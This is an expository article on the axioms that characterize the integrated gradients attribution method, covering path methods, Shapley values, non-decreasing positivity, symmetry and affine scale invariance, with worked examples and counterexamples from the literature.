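# Axiom sets that single out integrated gradients

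## Integrated gradients and the uniqueness claim of 2017

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. It compares the output at the input of interest with the output at a reference input and divides the difference among the input features, so each pixel of an image, for example, gets a number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and argued that no other method of its kind had the same desirable properties, which they called axioms. Their argument has gaps, but several later sets of axioms do single out IG. Some of these sets are much easier to accept than others.

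### What attribution is for

A network that labels photographs may have millions of parameters, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about why the network labeled one photograph "fireboat". Attribution is the narrower problem of determining how much each feature of a particular input accounts for the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from pictures of the retina, and found the attributions concentrated on what looked like lesions. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the word "charles" was an undesirable cue for yes/no questions. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined its features for atoms and for pairs of atoms.

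Attributions describe only the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading them causally. If a medical model gives blood pressure a large attribution, for example, that does not mean lowering a patient's blood pressure would change the outcome.

It is hard to test whether an attribution is right. One could blank out the pixels with the highest attributions and see how far the score drops, but the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of the altered data. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same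 prediction was below 0.5. These problems make an axiomatic approach appealing, in which one states the properties any reasonable method should have and then finds which methods have them.

### The formula

Let the model $F$ be a function that maps $n$ features to a real number (for a classifier, the score of one class). Let $x$ be the actual input and $x'$ the *baseline*, a reference input to compare it with. An *attribution method* takes $F$, $x$ and $x'$ and assigns each feature a number, its share of the change from $F(x')$ to $F(x)$. The baseline usually represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for image models and set the word embeddings to zero for text models.

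The obvious first idea is to take the gradient of $F$ at $x$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. It fails when the function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit. IG avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Write $\partial_i F$ for the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$, and $\Delta = x - x'$ for the change in the features. Then

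$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + t\Delta)\,dt.$$

All features move together from baseline to input, in a straight line and at constant speed. The attribution to feature $i$ is the average partial derivative with respect to that feature along the path, multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to input.

For $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the output goes from 0 to 1, so the two attributions must sum to 1. The partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. On the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal $t$, so the derivatives become $t^2$ and $2t^2$, and their integrals from 0 to 1 are $1/3$ and $2/3$. IG therefore gives $(1/3, 2/3)$. For a real network, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%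 of it.

Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which divides the cost of a joint project among its participants. In that setting, $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting the participants' demands $x$, the baseline is zero demand, and each attribution is one participant's share of the cost.

### Other paths, and averages over paths

Nothing in the idea of collecting gradients forces the line to be straight. A *path method* fixes some path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$ for each pair of baseline and input, without regard to $F$, and integrates the partial derivatives along it:

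$$A^\gamma_i(x,x',F) = \int_0^1 \dot\gamma_i(t)\,\partial_i F(\gamma(t))\,dt,$$

where $\dot\gamma_i(t)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ is changing at time $t$.

A *monotone path* is one along which no feature ever reverses direction. IG is the path method with the straight line, which is monotone.

The attributions depend on the choice of path. In the example, if $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so the whole change is attributed to $x_2$, giving $(0,1)$. Reversing the order gives $(1,0)$. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^k$, with $k>0$, the share of $x_1$ is $1/(2k+1)$. The straight line is the case $k=1$, and $k=2$ gives $(1/5, 4/5)$. Varying $k$ gives every split in which both shares are positive, and all of these curves are monotone.

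One can also average. An *ensemble of path methods* is a weighted average of path methods,

$$A(x,x',F) = \int A^\gamma(x,x',F)\,d\mu^{x,x'}(\gamma),$$

where the weights $\mu^{x,x'}$ are non-negative, add up to one and may depend on the input and the baseline but not on $F$.

The best-known ensemble is the *baseline Shapley value*. Start at the baseline, switch the features one at a time to their actual values, and credit each feature with the change in output at the moment of its switch. Then average over all $n!$ orders. If $z^{\pi,i}$ is the half-switched input just before feature $i$ has its turn in the order $\pi$, and $z^{\pi,i+}$ the input just after, then

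$$\mathrm{BS}_i(x,x',F) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \big[F(z^{\pi,i+}) - F(z^{\pi,i})\big].$$

Each order gives a path along the edges of the box between $x'$ and $x$. The example has two orders, with results $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which average to $(1/2, 1/2)$.

IG and the baseline Shapley value are more closely related than their formulas suggest. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) divide the change in every feature into $m$ equal steps, treat each step as a separate small feature, and compute the Shapley values of these small features. Each random order then gives a staircase path from baseline to input, and as $m$ grows the paths concentrate around the diagonal, which is the path of IG. For $x_1x_2^2$, the share of $x_1$ is $(2m+1)/(6m)$, which equals $1/2$ for $m=1$, $5/12$ for $m=2$ and $0.35$ for $m=10$, and tends to $1/3$.

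### Five axioms

Five properties recur throughout the literature on IG.

- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This matters wherever the score is a quantity in its own right, such as an insurance premium, because the attributions then account for all of it.
- *Linearity.* The attributions for $\alpha F + \beta G$ are $\alpha$ times those for $F$ plus $\beta$ times those for $G$. If a prediction is the average of several models' predictions, its explanation is then the average of their explanations.
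- *Dummy.* A feature on which $F$ does not depend gets zero. Anyone checking whether a loan model uses a forbidden feature needs at least this much.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Training can end in different weights for one and the same function, and the explanation should not hang on which weights it happened to reach.
- *Symmetry-preserving.* If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and the two have equal input values and equal baseline values, they get equal attributions. There is simply no ground for treating them differently.

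Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) used implementation invariance to reject DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer and can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. An attribution method defined as a rule that acts on the function $F$ satisfies this axiom automatically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) defines attribution methods this way and leaves the axiom out of its theorems.

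Every path method satisfies the first four axioms. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear, dummy holds because the integral of zero is zero, and completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals. Averaging preserves these properties, so every ensemble of path methods has them too, at least where the integrals exist. IG also preserves symmetry, since the straight line changes two interchangeable features at the same rate. The baseline Shapley value preserves symmetry as well, since each of the two features comes before the other in half of the orders.

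So for $x_1x_2^2$ the five axioms permit both $(1/3,2/3)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$. Symmetry does not rule out either one, since the function is not symmetric (it equals 4 at $(1,2)$ and 2 at $(2,1)$). Intuition supports either answer. We could give $x_2$ twice as much because it enters the product twice, or split evenly because switching either feature alone leaves the output unchanged. Any average of IG and the baseline Shapley value with fixed weights also satisfies the axioms, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that with continuous features infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry.

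### The argument in two steps

How, then, could Sundararajan and colleagues claim uniqueness? They argued in two steps.

1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. IG is the only path method that is symmetry-preserving.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a theorem on cost sharing, published by Eric Friedman in 2004, for its claim about path methods and gives no proof itself. It describes cost sharing as the same mathematical problem as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

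Sundararajan and colleagues did prove the claim about symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the idea with the symmetric function $F = x_1x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path and that of $x_2$ is the area above it, so a path that stays below the diagonal gives $x_1$ a smaller attribution than $x_2$. A path that crosses the diagonal could still make the two areas equal. For that case, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a symmetric function that changes only over a stretch of the path where one feature is ahead of the other. The two attributions then cannot be equal, so a symmetry-preserving path can never leave the diagonal.

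Even on its own terms, the argument has a gap, because its two claims cover different sets of methods. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that "path methods" in the first claim must include ensembles, since an average of methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them. The symmetry claim, however, covers only single paths, so it does not rule out the baseline Shapley value, which averages over paths. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in a remark that averaging over paths admits the Shapley value, and that preferring one method's answer to the other's seems "somewhat subjective".

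Their reasons for setting it aside were mostly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network. They also suspected that the half-switched images, part black and part picture, would distort the attributions, because such images may be unlike anything the network saw in training. These reasons are fair, but they are not axioms, so even if both steps had been sound, the 2017 axioms would have singled out IG only among methods that use one path.

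As stated, neither step is sound. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the claim about path methods. Friedman's theorem concerns costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as its inputs rise, and without those restrictions a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms. Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about the straight line. Symmetry constrains the path only where two features share both their input value and their baseline value, and elsewhere the path may bend. They did not take this as a case against IG, and saw no reason to give up straight lines without a justification for the alternative.

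IG still satisfies all five axioms, but after the refutations we can no longer infer from those axioms that a method must be IG. This matters because people do use other paths. *Blur Integrated Gradients*, one of several variants that *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists, follows an image as it gradually comes into focus. *Guided Integrated Gradients* changes the features with small gradients first. Its path therefore depends on the model, so it falls outside the definition of a path method above and is not guaranteed to satisfy linearity. The 2017 properties remain the usual checklist. For example, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a variant for features that depend on one another, checks each property in turn and reports that the variant fails one.

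### The repairs

Several further conditions have since come forward to close the gaps, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn set out these five:

- Non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when $F$ never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. Added to completeness, linearity and dummy, it leaves exactly the ensembles of monotone path methods, for smooth enough models.
- Affine scale invariance, under which a change of units makes no difference. Together with symmetry it singles out IG among monotone path methods.
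- Proportionality, a condition on models that depend only on the sum of the features. It singles out IG in combination with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance.
- A rule for dividing the value of a monomial such as $x_1x_2^2$, with a continuity condition that extends it to other functions.
- Symmetric monotonicity, which compares how strongly two models respond to two features. It joins completeness, linearity and dummy.

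## Non-decreasing positivity

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved the theorem behind the 2017 claim about path methods. With $F(x)$ as the cost of meeting the demands $x_1,\dots,x_n \ge 0$ of $n$ agents, the theorem has these premises:

- $F(0)=0$, $F$ has continuous partial derivatives, and $F$ never falls when a demand rises.
- The baseline is zero demand.
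- No agent's share is ever negative.

Under these premises, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods.

The premises make sense for costs, since meeting a larger demand does not cost less and nobody should earn money by demanding something, but they do not fit neural networks. Brightening a pixel can lower the score for "fireboat", the baseline can be any image, and a network with ReLU units is not differentiable everywhere. Some attributions must also be negative whenever the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, because completeness then makes them sum to a negative number.

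Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already recognized part of the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. They treated attribution as a generalization of cost sharing in which $F$ need not be monotone, so negative attributions can make sense. They wrote only that they "suspect" Friedman's theorem has an analogue for attribution, and none of their formal results relied on it. Six years later, Sundararajan and colleagues asserted the analogue without that caveat.

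Most of the mismatches are harmless. We can shift the baseline to zero, subtract a constant from $F$, and make a decreasing function increasing by adding a linear one. But the result is false without the last premise, which acts as a fourth axiom even though it looks like part of the definition of a cost share.

### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues showed this with a path that takes a detour. Let $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path runs from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On the way up, $x_1=0$, so the output stays at 0 and neither feature gets any attribution. On the way across, $x_2=1$ and the output rises from 0 to 1, all of which is attributed to $x_1$. On the way down, the output falls back to 0 and $x_2$ gets $-1$, so the attributions are $(1,-1)$.

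The attributions $(1,-1)$ sum to zero, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies linearity and dummy like any other path method. But a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ cannot change $x_2$, so the output is zero along the whole path and the attributions are $(0,0)$. Therefore, no average of monotone paths can produce $(1,-1)$.

The same path gives an even stranger result for $G = x_1 - x_1x_2$. Only $x_1$ changes between the baseline and the input, and $G$ rises from 0 to 1, yet by linearity the attributions are $(1,0)-(1,-1)=(0,1)$, so the whole increase is attributed to $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to exclude this by requiring that if the baseline and the input differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. They took this requirement to follow from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it follows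 for monotone paths and not for attribution methods in general.

Adding that requirement as an axiom would not be enough to repair the theorem, as a second path from the same paper shows. For baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the path runs once around the unit square and then goes straight to the input. For any other baseline and input, the same shape is stretched to fit the box between them. If only one feature changes, the box shrinks to a line, the path stays on that line, and the feature is credited with the whole change in the output.

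For $F = x_1x_2^2$ the five stretches contribute as follows.

| Stretch | What happens | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)\to(1,0)$ | output stays at 0 | $0$ | $0$ |
| $(1,0)\to(1,1)$ | $x_2$ raises it to 1 | $0$ | $1$ |
| $(1,1)\to(0,1)$ | $x_1$ lowers it to 0 | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $(0,1)\to(0,0)$ | output stays at 0 | $0$ | $0$ |
| $(0,0)\to(1,1)$ | the straight line of IG | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |
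| Total | | $-2/3$ | $5/3$ |

Raising $x_1$ never lowers $x_1x_2^2$ on this square, yet the method assigns $x_1$ an attribution of $-2/3$. Because the path keeps its shape when the box stretches, the method also satisfies affine scale invariance (ASI), which means that changing units doesn't change the attributions. The method is therefore a counterexample to the claim, made by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan when they introduced Blur Integrated Gradients in 2020, that only path methods in Friedman's sense satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and ASI.

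A path can loop any number of times. For $x_1x_2$, going clockwise around the square $n$ times and then straight to $(1,1)$ gives the attributions $(1/2+n,\ 1/2-n)$, where a negative $n$ means counterclockwise loops. Averages of such paths give every pair of numbers that sums to 1. So for the simplest interaction between two features, the 2017 axioms on path methods determine only the total attribution.

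### The axiom

Lundstrom and colleagues restored the missing premise as an axiom. A function $F$ is *non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$* if its value never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. *Non-decreasing positivity* (NDP) is then the condition that

$$A_i(x,x',F)\ge 0 \text{ for every feature } i, \text{ whenever } F \text{ is non-decreasing from } x' \text{ to } x.$$

NDP concerns movement from the baseline toward the input, which may mean increasing one feature and decreasing another. Suppose a credit score rises with income and falls with debt. The baseline applicant earns 20,000 and owes 10,000, and the actual applicant earns 40,000 and owes 2,000. Both changes can only raise the score, so under NDP neither income nor debt may get a negative attribution.

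NDP allows some negative attributions. For $x_1x_2^2 - x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG gives $(-2/3, 2/3)$. The negative attribution is reasonable because raising $x_1$ lowers the output almost everywhere on the unit square.

With NDP in place of the premise about shares, Friedman's result carries over. For models with continuous partial derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. (An extension covers many ReLU networks.)

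### How the proof runs

One direction has a short proof. If $F$ is non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ and the path $\gamma$ is monotone, then $\dot\gamma_i$ and $\partial_i F$ never have opposite signs. Their product is therefore non-negative, and so are its integral and any average of such integrals.

For the other direction, take any method $A$ with the four properties. The proof begins with a lemma that needs only linearity and dummy: the attribution of feature $i$ depends on $F$ only through the partial derivative $\partial_i F$. Suppose $F$ and $G$ have the same $i$-th partial derivative everywhere. Then $F-G$ does not depend on feature $i$, so by dummy

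$$A_i(x,x',F)-A_i(x,x',G)=A_i(x,x',F-G)=0.$$

It follows that adding a constant to $F$ changes no attribution, and we may assume $F(x')=0$.

Next, the attributions depend only on the values of $F$ in the box between $x'$ and $x$. If $G$ and $H$ agree on the box, then $G-H$ is zero there, so both $G-H$ and $H-G$ are non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$. Their attributions are non-negative by NDP and each other's negatives by linearity, so they are zero. This step already excludes the detour through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, whose attributions come from outside the box.

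We can now measure each feature by its distance from the baseline, counted positively in the direction of the input. The baseline becomes zero, the input has no negative coordinates, and monotone paths remain monotone. This only rewrites $A$ in other coordinates, so the proof does not need ASI.

What remains is that $F$ may fall. Its partial derivatives are continuous on a closed box, so they cannot go below some finite value. We can therefore choose constants $c_i$ large enough that

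$$\tilde F(y) = F(y) + \sum_i c_i y_i$$

is non-decreasing in every feature. For $x_1x_2^2 - x_1$, adding $x_1$ is enough. The function $\tilde F$ is a legitimate cost function, NDP guarantees non-negative shares, and Friedman's theorem applies. It supplies weights $\mu$ on the monotone paths, the same for all cost functions, with

$$A_i(\tilde F) = \int A_i^\gamma(\tilde F)\,d\mu(\gamma).$$

The linear part then cancels. By dummy and completeness, any method must attribute $c_i\Delta_i$ to feature $i$ for the function $\sum_j c_jy_j$, where $\Delta_i$ is measured in the new coordinates. Every path method gives the same attribution, so subtracting $c_i\Delta_i$ from both sides shows that $A_i(F)$ is the same average over monotone paths. Undoing the change of coordinates completes the proof.

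Friedman's theorem derives paths from axioms that do not mention them, which is the hardest part here. To see why this is possible, it helps to picture a flow. By the lemma, $A_i$ is a linear function of $\partial_iF$. If $A_i$ is also non-negative whenever $\partial_iF$ is, it must be a weighted total of the values of $\partial_iF$ over the box, with non-negative weights. The weight at a point can be pictured as the amount of flow through that point in direction $i$. Completeness then requires one unit of flow to leave the baseline and reach the input, with none appearing or vanishing on the way. Since no part of the flow runs backwards, it cannot circulate, and it splits into routes that never reverse, which are the monotone paths.

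Sun and Sundararajan proved a finite version in 2011 for multilinear functions, which are sums of products that each contain a feature at most once, such as $x_1x_2 + 3x_2x_3$. For these functions, the flow can run along the edges of the box. They showed that every method with additivity, a local form of dummy and a condition close to NDP is a weighted average over the orders in which one can switch the features.

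### What NDP means for an ordinary network

NDP rarely applies directly to an image classifier, because a classifier is hardly ever non-decreasing in all its pixels at once. Combined with linearity and dummy, NDP has consequences for far more models.

Sun and Sundararajan required *conditional nonnegativity*: if $F$ is non-decreasing in feature $i$, whatever it does in the others, the attribution of $i$ must not have the opposite sign to the change in $i$. Lundstrom and colleagues derived this one-feature form from NDP and the other axioms by reusing the linear function, although it looks much stronger than NDP. If moving feature $i$ toward the input never lowers $F$, we can add linear terms in the other features until the same is true of them. These terms do not affect $\partial_iF$, so by the lemma they do not affect the attribution of $i$, which is non-negative by NDP.

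We can go one step further. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest values of $\partial_iF$ on the box. Applying the one-feature form to $F - m x_i$ and to $Mx_i - F$ gives, for a feature that changes,

$$m \;\le\; \frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{\Delta_i} \;\le\; M.$$

The attribution per unit of change must lie within the range of slopes the model has between baseline and input. Given the other axioms, this condition is equivalent to non-decreasing positivity (NDP), and it applies to every smooth model.

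In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which violate completeness because they sum to 130.5 rather than 86. These are the upper ends of the ranges that NDP allows: 1 to 18 for the amount, 44 to 82.5 for the price and 2 to 30 for the exchange rate. IG and the baseline Shapley value agree on this function and give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

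### What remains open

Those ranges are wide, and NDP does little to narrow the choice within them. IG, the baseline Shapley value and every weighted average of the two satisfy NDP because they are ensembles of monotone path methods. For $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the four axioms exclude $(-2/3,5/3)$ but permit every split into two non-negative shares that sum to 1.

The four axioms also do not relate the attributions for one input to those for another. Each concerns a single input and baseline, and constrains either how the attributions change with the model or what they add up to. The weights on the paths may change with the input and the baseline, so a method could use IG for one photograph and the baseline Shapley value for the next without violating any axiom.

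If $F$ is a sum of functions of one feature each, $F = f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$, then completeness, linearity and dummy already force $A_i = f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$, as Sun and Sundararajan show. Even the looping path gives this answer. The surviving methods differ only in how they handle interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### Is NDP a natural requirement?

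Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify NDP on the grounds that a feature should not be blamed for a fall in the output if moving it from its baseline value to its actual value never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other features. For input features, it is hard to see what a negative attribution could mean in such a case. If an applicant were told that her higher income had counted against her, under a model in which higher income can only help, she would reasonably conclude that the explanation was faulty.

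The best reason for doubt comes from inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed *conductance* in 2018 as a way to attribute an output to internal neurons. Write the network as $F(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H(x)$ lists the activations of one hidden layer. While the input moves along the straight line $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, the activations trace a path of their own, and the conductance of neuron $j$ is the path integral along it:

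$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d}{dt}H_j(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

An activation can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily, so this path need not be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone path methods are useful.

Suppose that one neuron has activation $t$ and another $4t(1-t)$, and that the rest of the network multiplies the two. Their conductances are $2/3$ and $-2/3$, so the second neuron gets a negative attribution even though the product never falls when its activation rises. Because that neuron starts and ends at zero, a monotone path would have to keep it at zero throughout and would give $(0,0)$. That result is tidier, but it doesn't reflect how the network behaves on the line between baseline and input.

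This does not contradict the theorem, because the path through the hidden layer depends on the first half of the network and is not fixed in advance. But it does weaken the intuition behind NDP. A monotone path is the obvious choice when the features can be set independently, as with income and debt. It is less obvious when some combinations of values never occur. Pixels can raise the same difficulty. As an image comes into focus in Blur Integrated Gradients, a dark pixel beside a bright spot grows brighter before it turns dark again, so the path is not monotone. NDP still seems a mild demand for ordinary input features, but it rules out this method, whose designers chose the path to make the intermediate images more natural.

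### The conjecture about non-monotone paths

Rejecting NDP on these grounds leaves completeness, linearity and dummy. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the methods satisfying these three axioms are exactly the ensembles of path methods, monotone or not, in which path length has an upper bound.

The bound on path length is needed because paths can loop. For $x_1x_2$, each clockwise loop around the unit square adds $(1,-1)$ to the attributions. Suppose a path with 2 loops has weight $1/2$, a path with 4 loops has weight $1/4$, a path with 8 loops has weight $1/8$, and so on. Each path then contributes $(1,-1)$ to the weighted average, so the average is $(\infty,-\infty)$ and completeness fails. If the direction of the loops alternates from one path to the next, the partial sums oscillate and the average does not converge. A bound on length prevents both problems.

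Lundstrom and colleagues left the conjecture open, and none of the theorems that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in 2025 settles it. For smooth models, however, a simple example shows that it cannot be right as stated. Start from IG and move a second derivative from one feature to another:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + \Delta_1\Delta_2\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x'), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - \Delta_1\Delta_2\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x'),$$

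with all other attributions as in IG. The extra terms cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because derivatives are linear. If $F$ does not depend on one of the two features, the mixed derivative is zero, so dummy holds as well.

Yet this method is not an ensemble of paths of bounded length. Let $F = x_1\sin(kx_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\sin(kx_2)$, which stays between $-1$ and $1$. A path of length at most $L$ therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution between $-L$ and $L$, and so does any average of such paths. But the extra term equals $k$, which we can make as large as we like. A correct version of the conjecture would need at least one more condition, to prevent arbitrarily large attributions when the partial derivatives are small. NDP does this by keeping each attribution within the range of the model's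 partial derivatives.

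## Symmetry and affine scale invariance for a single path

Adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP) to completeness, linearity and dummy leaves only the ensembles of monotone path methods. To get from these to IG, we have to restrict ourselves to a single path and then show that it is straight. Symmetry and affine scale invariance (ASI) together are enough to show this, but the 2017 argument used symmetry alone, which is not.

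### Where symmetry does not apply

Symmetry constrains the path only between features that share both their baseline value and their input value. A monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ therefore has to follow the diagonal, but a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ may take any shape because the axiom does not apply.

The amount of freedom this leaves depends on the data. In an image with a black baseline, pixels of equal brightness have to move together. With 256 levels of brightness, there can be 255 groups of moving pixels, and any group can move faster than another. In a table of ages, incomes and debts, two features rarely share both an input value and a baseline value, so symmetry leaves the path almost entirely free. Even *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which lets the path depend on the model, includes a proof that its method preserves symmetry.

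Lerma and Lucas used this freedom to construct a counterexample with two features. Their path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + t\Delta_i - t(1-t)\,g\,\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i), \qquad g = (x_1'-x_2')^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i)$ is $1$, $-1$ or $0$ according to the sign of $\Delta_i$. The number $g$ is zero exactly when the two features share both values, and then the path is the straight line of IG. Otherwise both features lag behind the straight line's schedule by the same amount, and the path generally bends. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ we have $g=\tfrac14$, and halfway through the path is at $(\tfrac7{16},\tfrac3{16})$ instead of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$. For $F=x_1x_2$ the attributions are $11/48$ and $13/48$, or about 0.23 and 0.27, while IG gives 0.25 to each feature.

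Lerma and Lucas's paths are monotone only if $g$ is no larger than the change in either feature, so their claim that the sign factor keeps the paths monotone is not true in general. From $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, for example, $g=4$ and the second feature follows $4t^2-3t$, which falls to $-9/16$ before it rises to 1. The uniqueness claim is still false despite this error, because other bent paths are monotone and preserve symmetry.

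They admit that the example is artificial and keep to straight lines because these are the simplest paths with the desired properties. Simplicity is a sensible reason to go on using IG, but it is a separate argument from symmetry.

### A path that depends on the units

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler counterexample, which is always monotone:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + \Delta_i\, t^{\Delta_i^2}.$$

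Two features with the same baseline and input values have the same exponent, so they move together and the method preserves symmetry. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$, however, the first feature follows $t$ and the second follows $\tfrac12t^{1/4}$, which has covered half its distance by $t=1/16$. For $F=x_1x_2$ the attributions are

$$A_1=\int_0^1 \tfrac12 t^{1/4}\,dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2=\int_0^1 t\cdot\tfrac18 t^{-3/4}\,dt = 0.1,$$

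compared with 0.25 each for IG.

If we halve the unit of the second feature, for instance by recording a length in half-metres instead of metres, its input value becomes 1. The model must then become $y_1y_2/2$ to produce the same outputs. Both features now change by 1, so the path is straight and the same method gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. The explanation has changed even though the model makes the same predictions for the same objects.

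Changing a feature's units can greatly change the attributions. With a zero baseline, the method gives the first feature the fraction $\Delta_1^2/(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2)$ of a product $x_1x_2$. Suppose spending is amount times price, and the amount rises from zero to one item while the price rises from zero to one dollar. Each feature gets half of the increase in spending if the price is measured in dollars, but the price gets 10,000/10,001 of it if measured in cents, because the price then rises by 100 instead of 1.

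### A stronger symmetry axiom

Before turning to units, one could try to strengthen symmetry so that it also covers features with unequal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered such an axiom, strong symmetry-preserving. Let $x^*$ be $x$ with the values of features $i$ and $j$ swapped. If swapping the two features never changes $F$, the axiom requires

$$A_i(x,x',F) = A_j(x^*,x'^*,F).$$

If a model treats savings at two banks alike, exchanging the two balances must also exchange the two accounts' attributions.

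This symmetry condition requires the path between two points and the path between their mirror images to mirror each other, but it allows both to bend. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexample, all paths are straight except two. The path from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ turns at $(2,0)$, and the path from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ turns at $(0,2)$. For $x_1x_2$, the path through $(2,0)$ gives attributions of $(0,2)$, while IG gives $(0.5,1.5)$.

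The path with exponents $\Delta_i^2$ also satisfies the stronger axiom, because its formula is the same for every feature. Sun and Sundararajan's anonymity axiom requires that relabelling the features never affect the attributions, whether or not the model is symmetric. Adopting it would not help either, because mirrored paths also satisfy it.

### What affine scale invariance requires

ASI excludes the dependence on units directly. Let $T$ replace the value $x_i$ of one feature by $cx_i+d$, with $c\neq0$, and leave the other features alone. The axiom requires

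$$A(x,x',F) = A\big(T(x),\,T(x'),\,F\circ T^{-1}\big),$$

where $F\circ T^{-1}$ is the model that first undoes the change and then applies $F$. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, $T$ converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The adjusted model takes a Celsius temperature, converts it back to Fahrenheit and runs the original model. A rise from 50 to 68 °F is a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the attribution must be the same either way. IG satisfies this because the change in Celsius is $5/9$ as large while the slope per degree is $9/5$ as large.

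The zero point matters as well as the unit. Sun and Sundararajan distinguish ASI from scale invariance, a weaker axiom used in cost sharing that covers only changes of unit. In cost sharing the baseline is always zero demand, but with other baselines the weaker axiom is not enough. For features with non-negative baselines and positive inputs, consider the path

$$\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+\Delta_i\,t^{\,1+x_i'/x_i}.$$

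The ratio $x_i'/x_i$ is the same in every unit, so this method satisfies scale invariance. It also preserves symmetry. But for the function $x_1x_2$, going from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, it gives attributions of $(0.6,1.4)$, while IG gives $(0.5,1.5)$.

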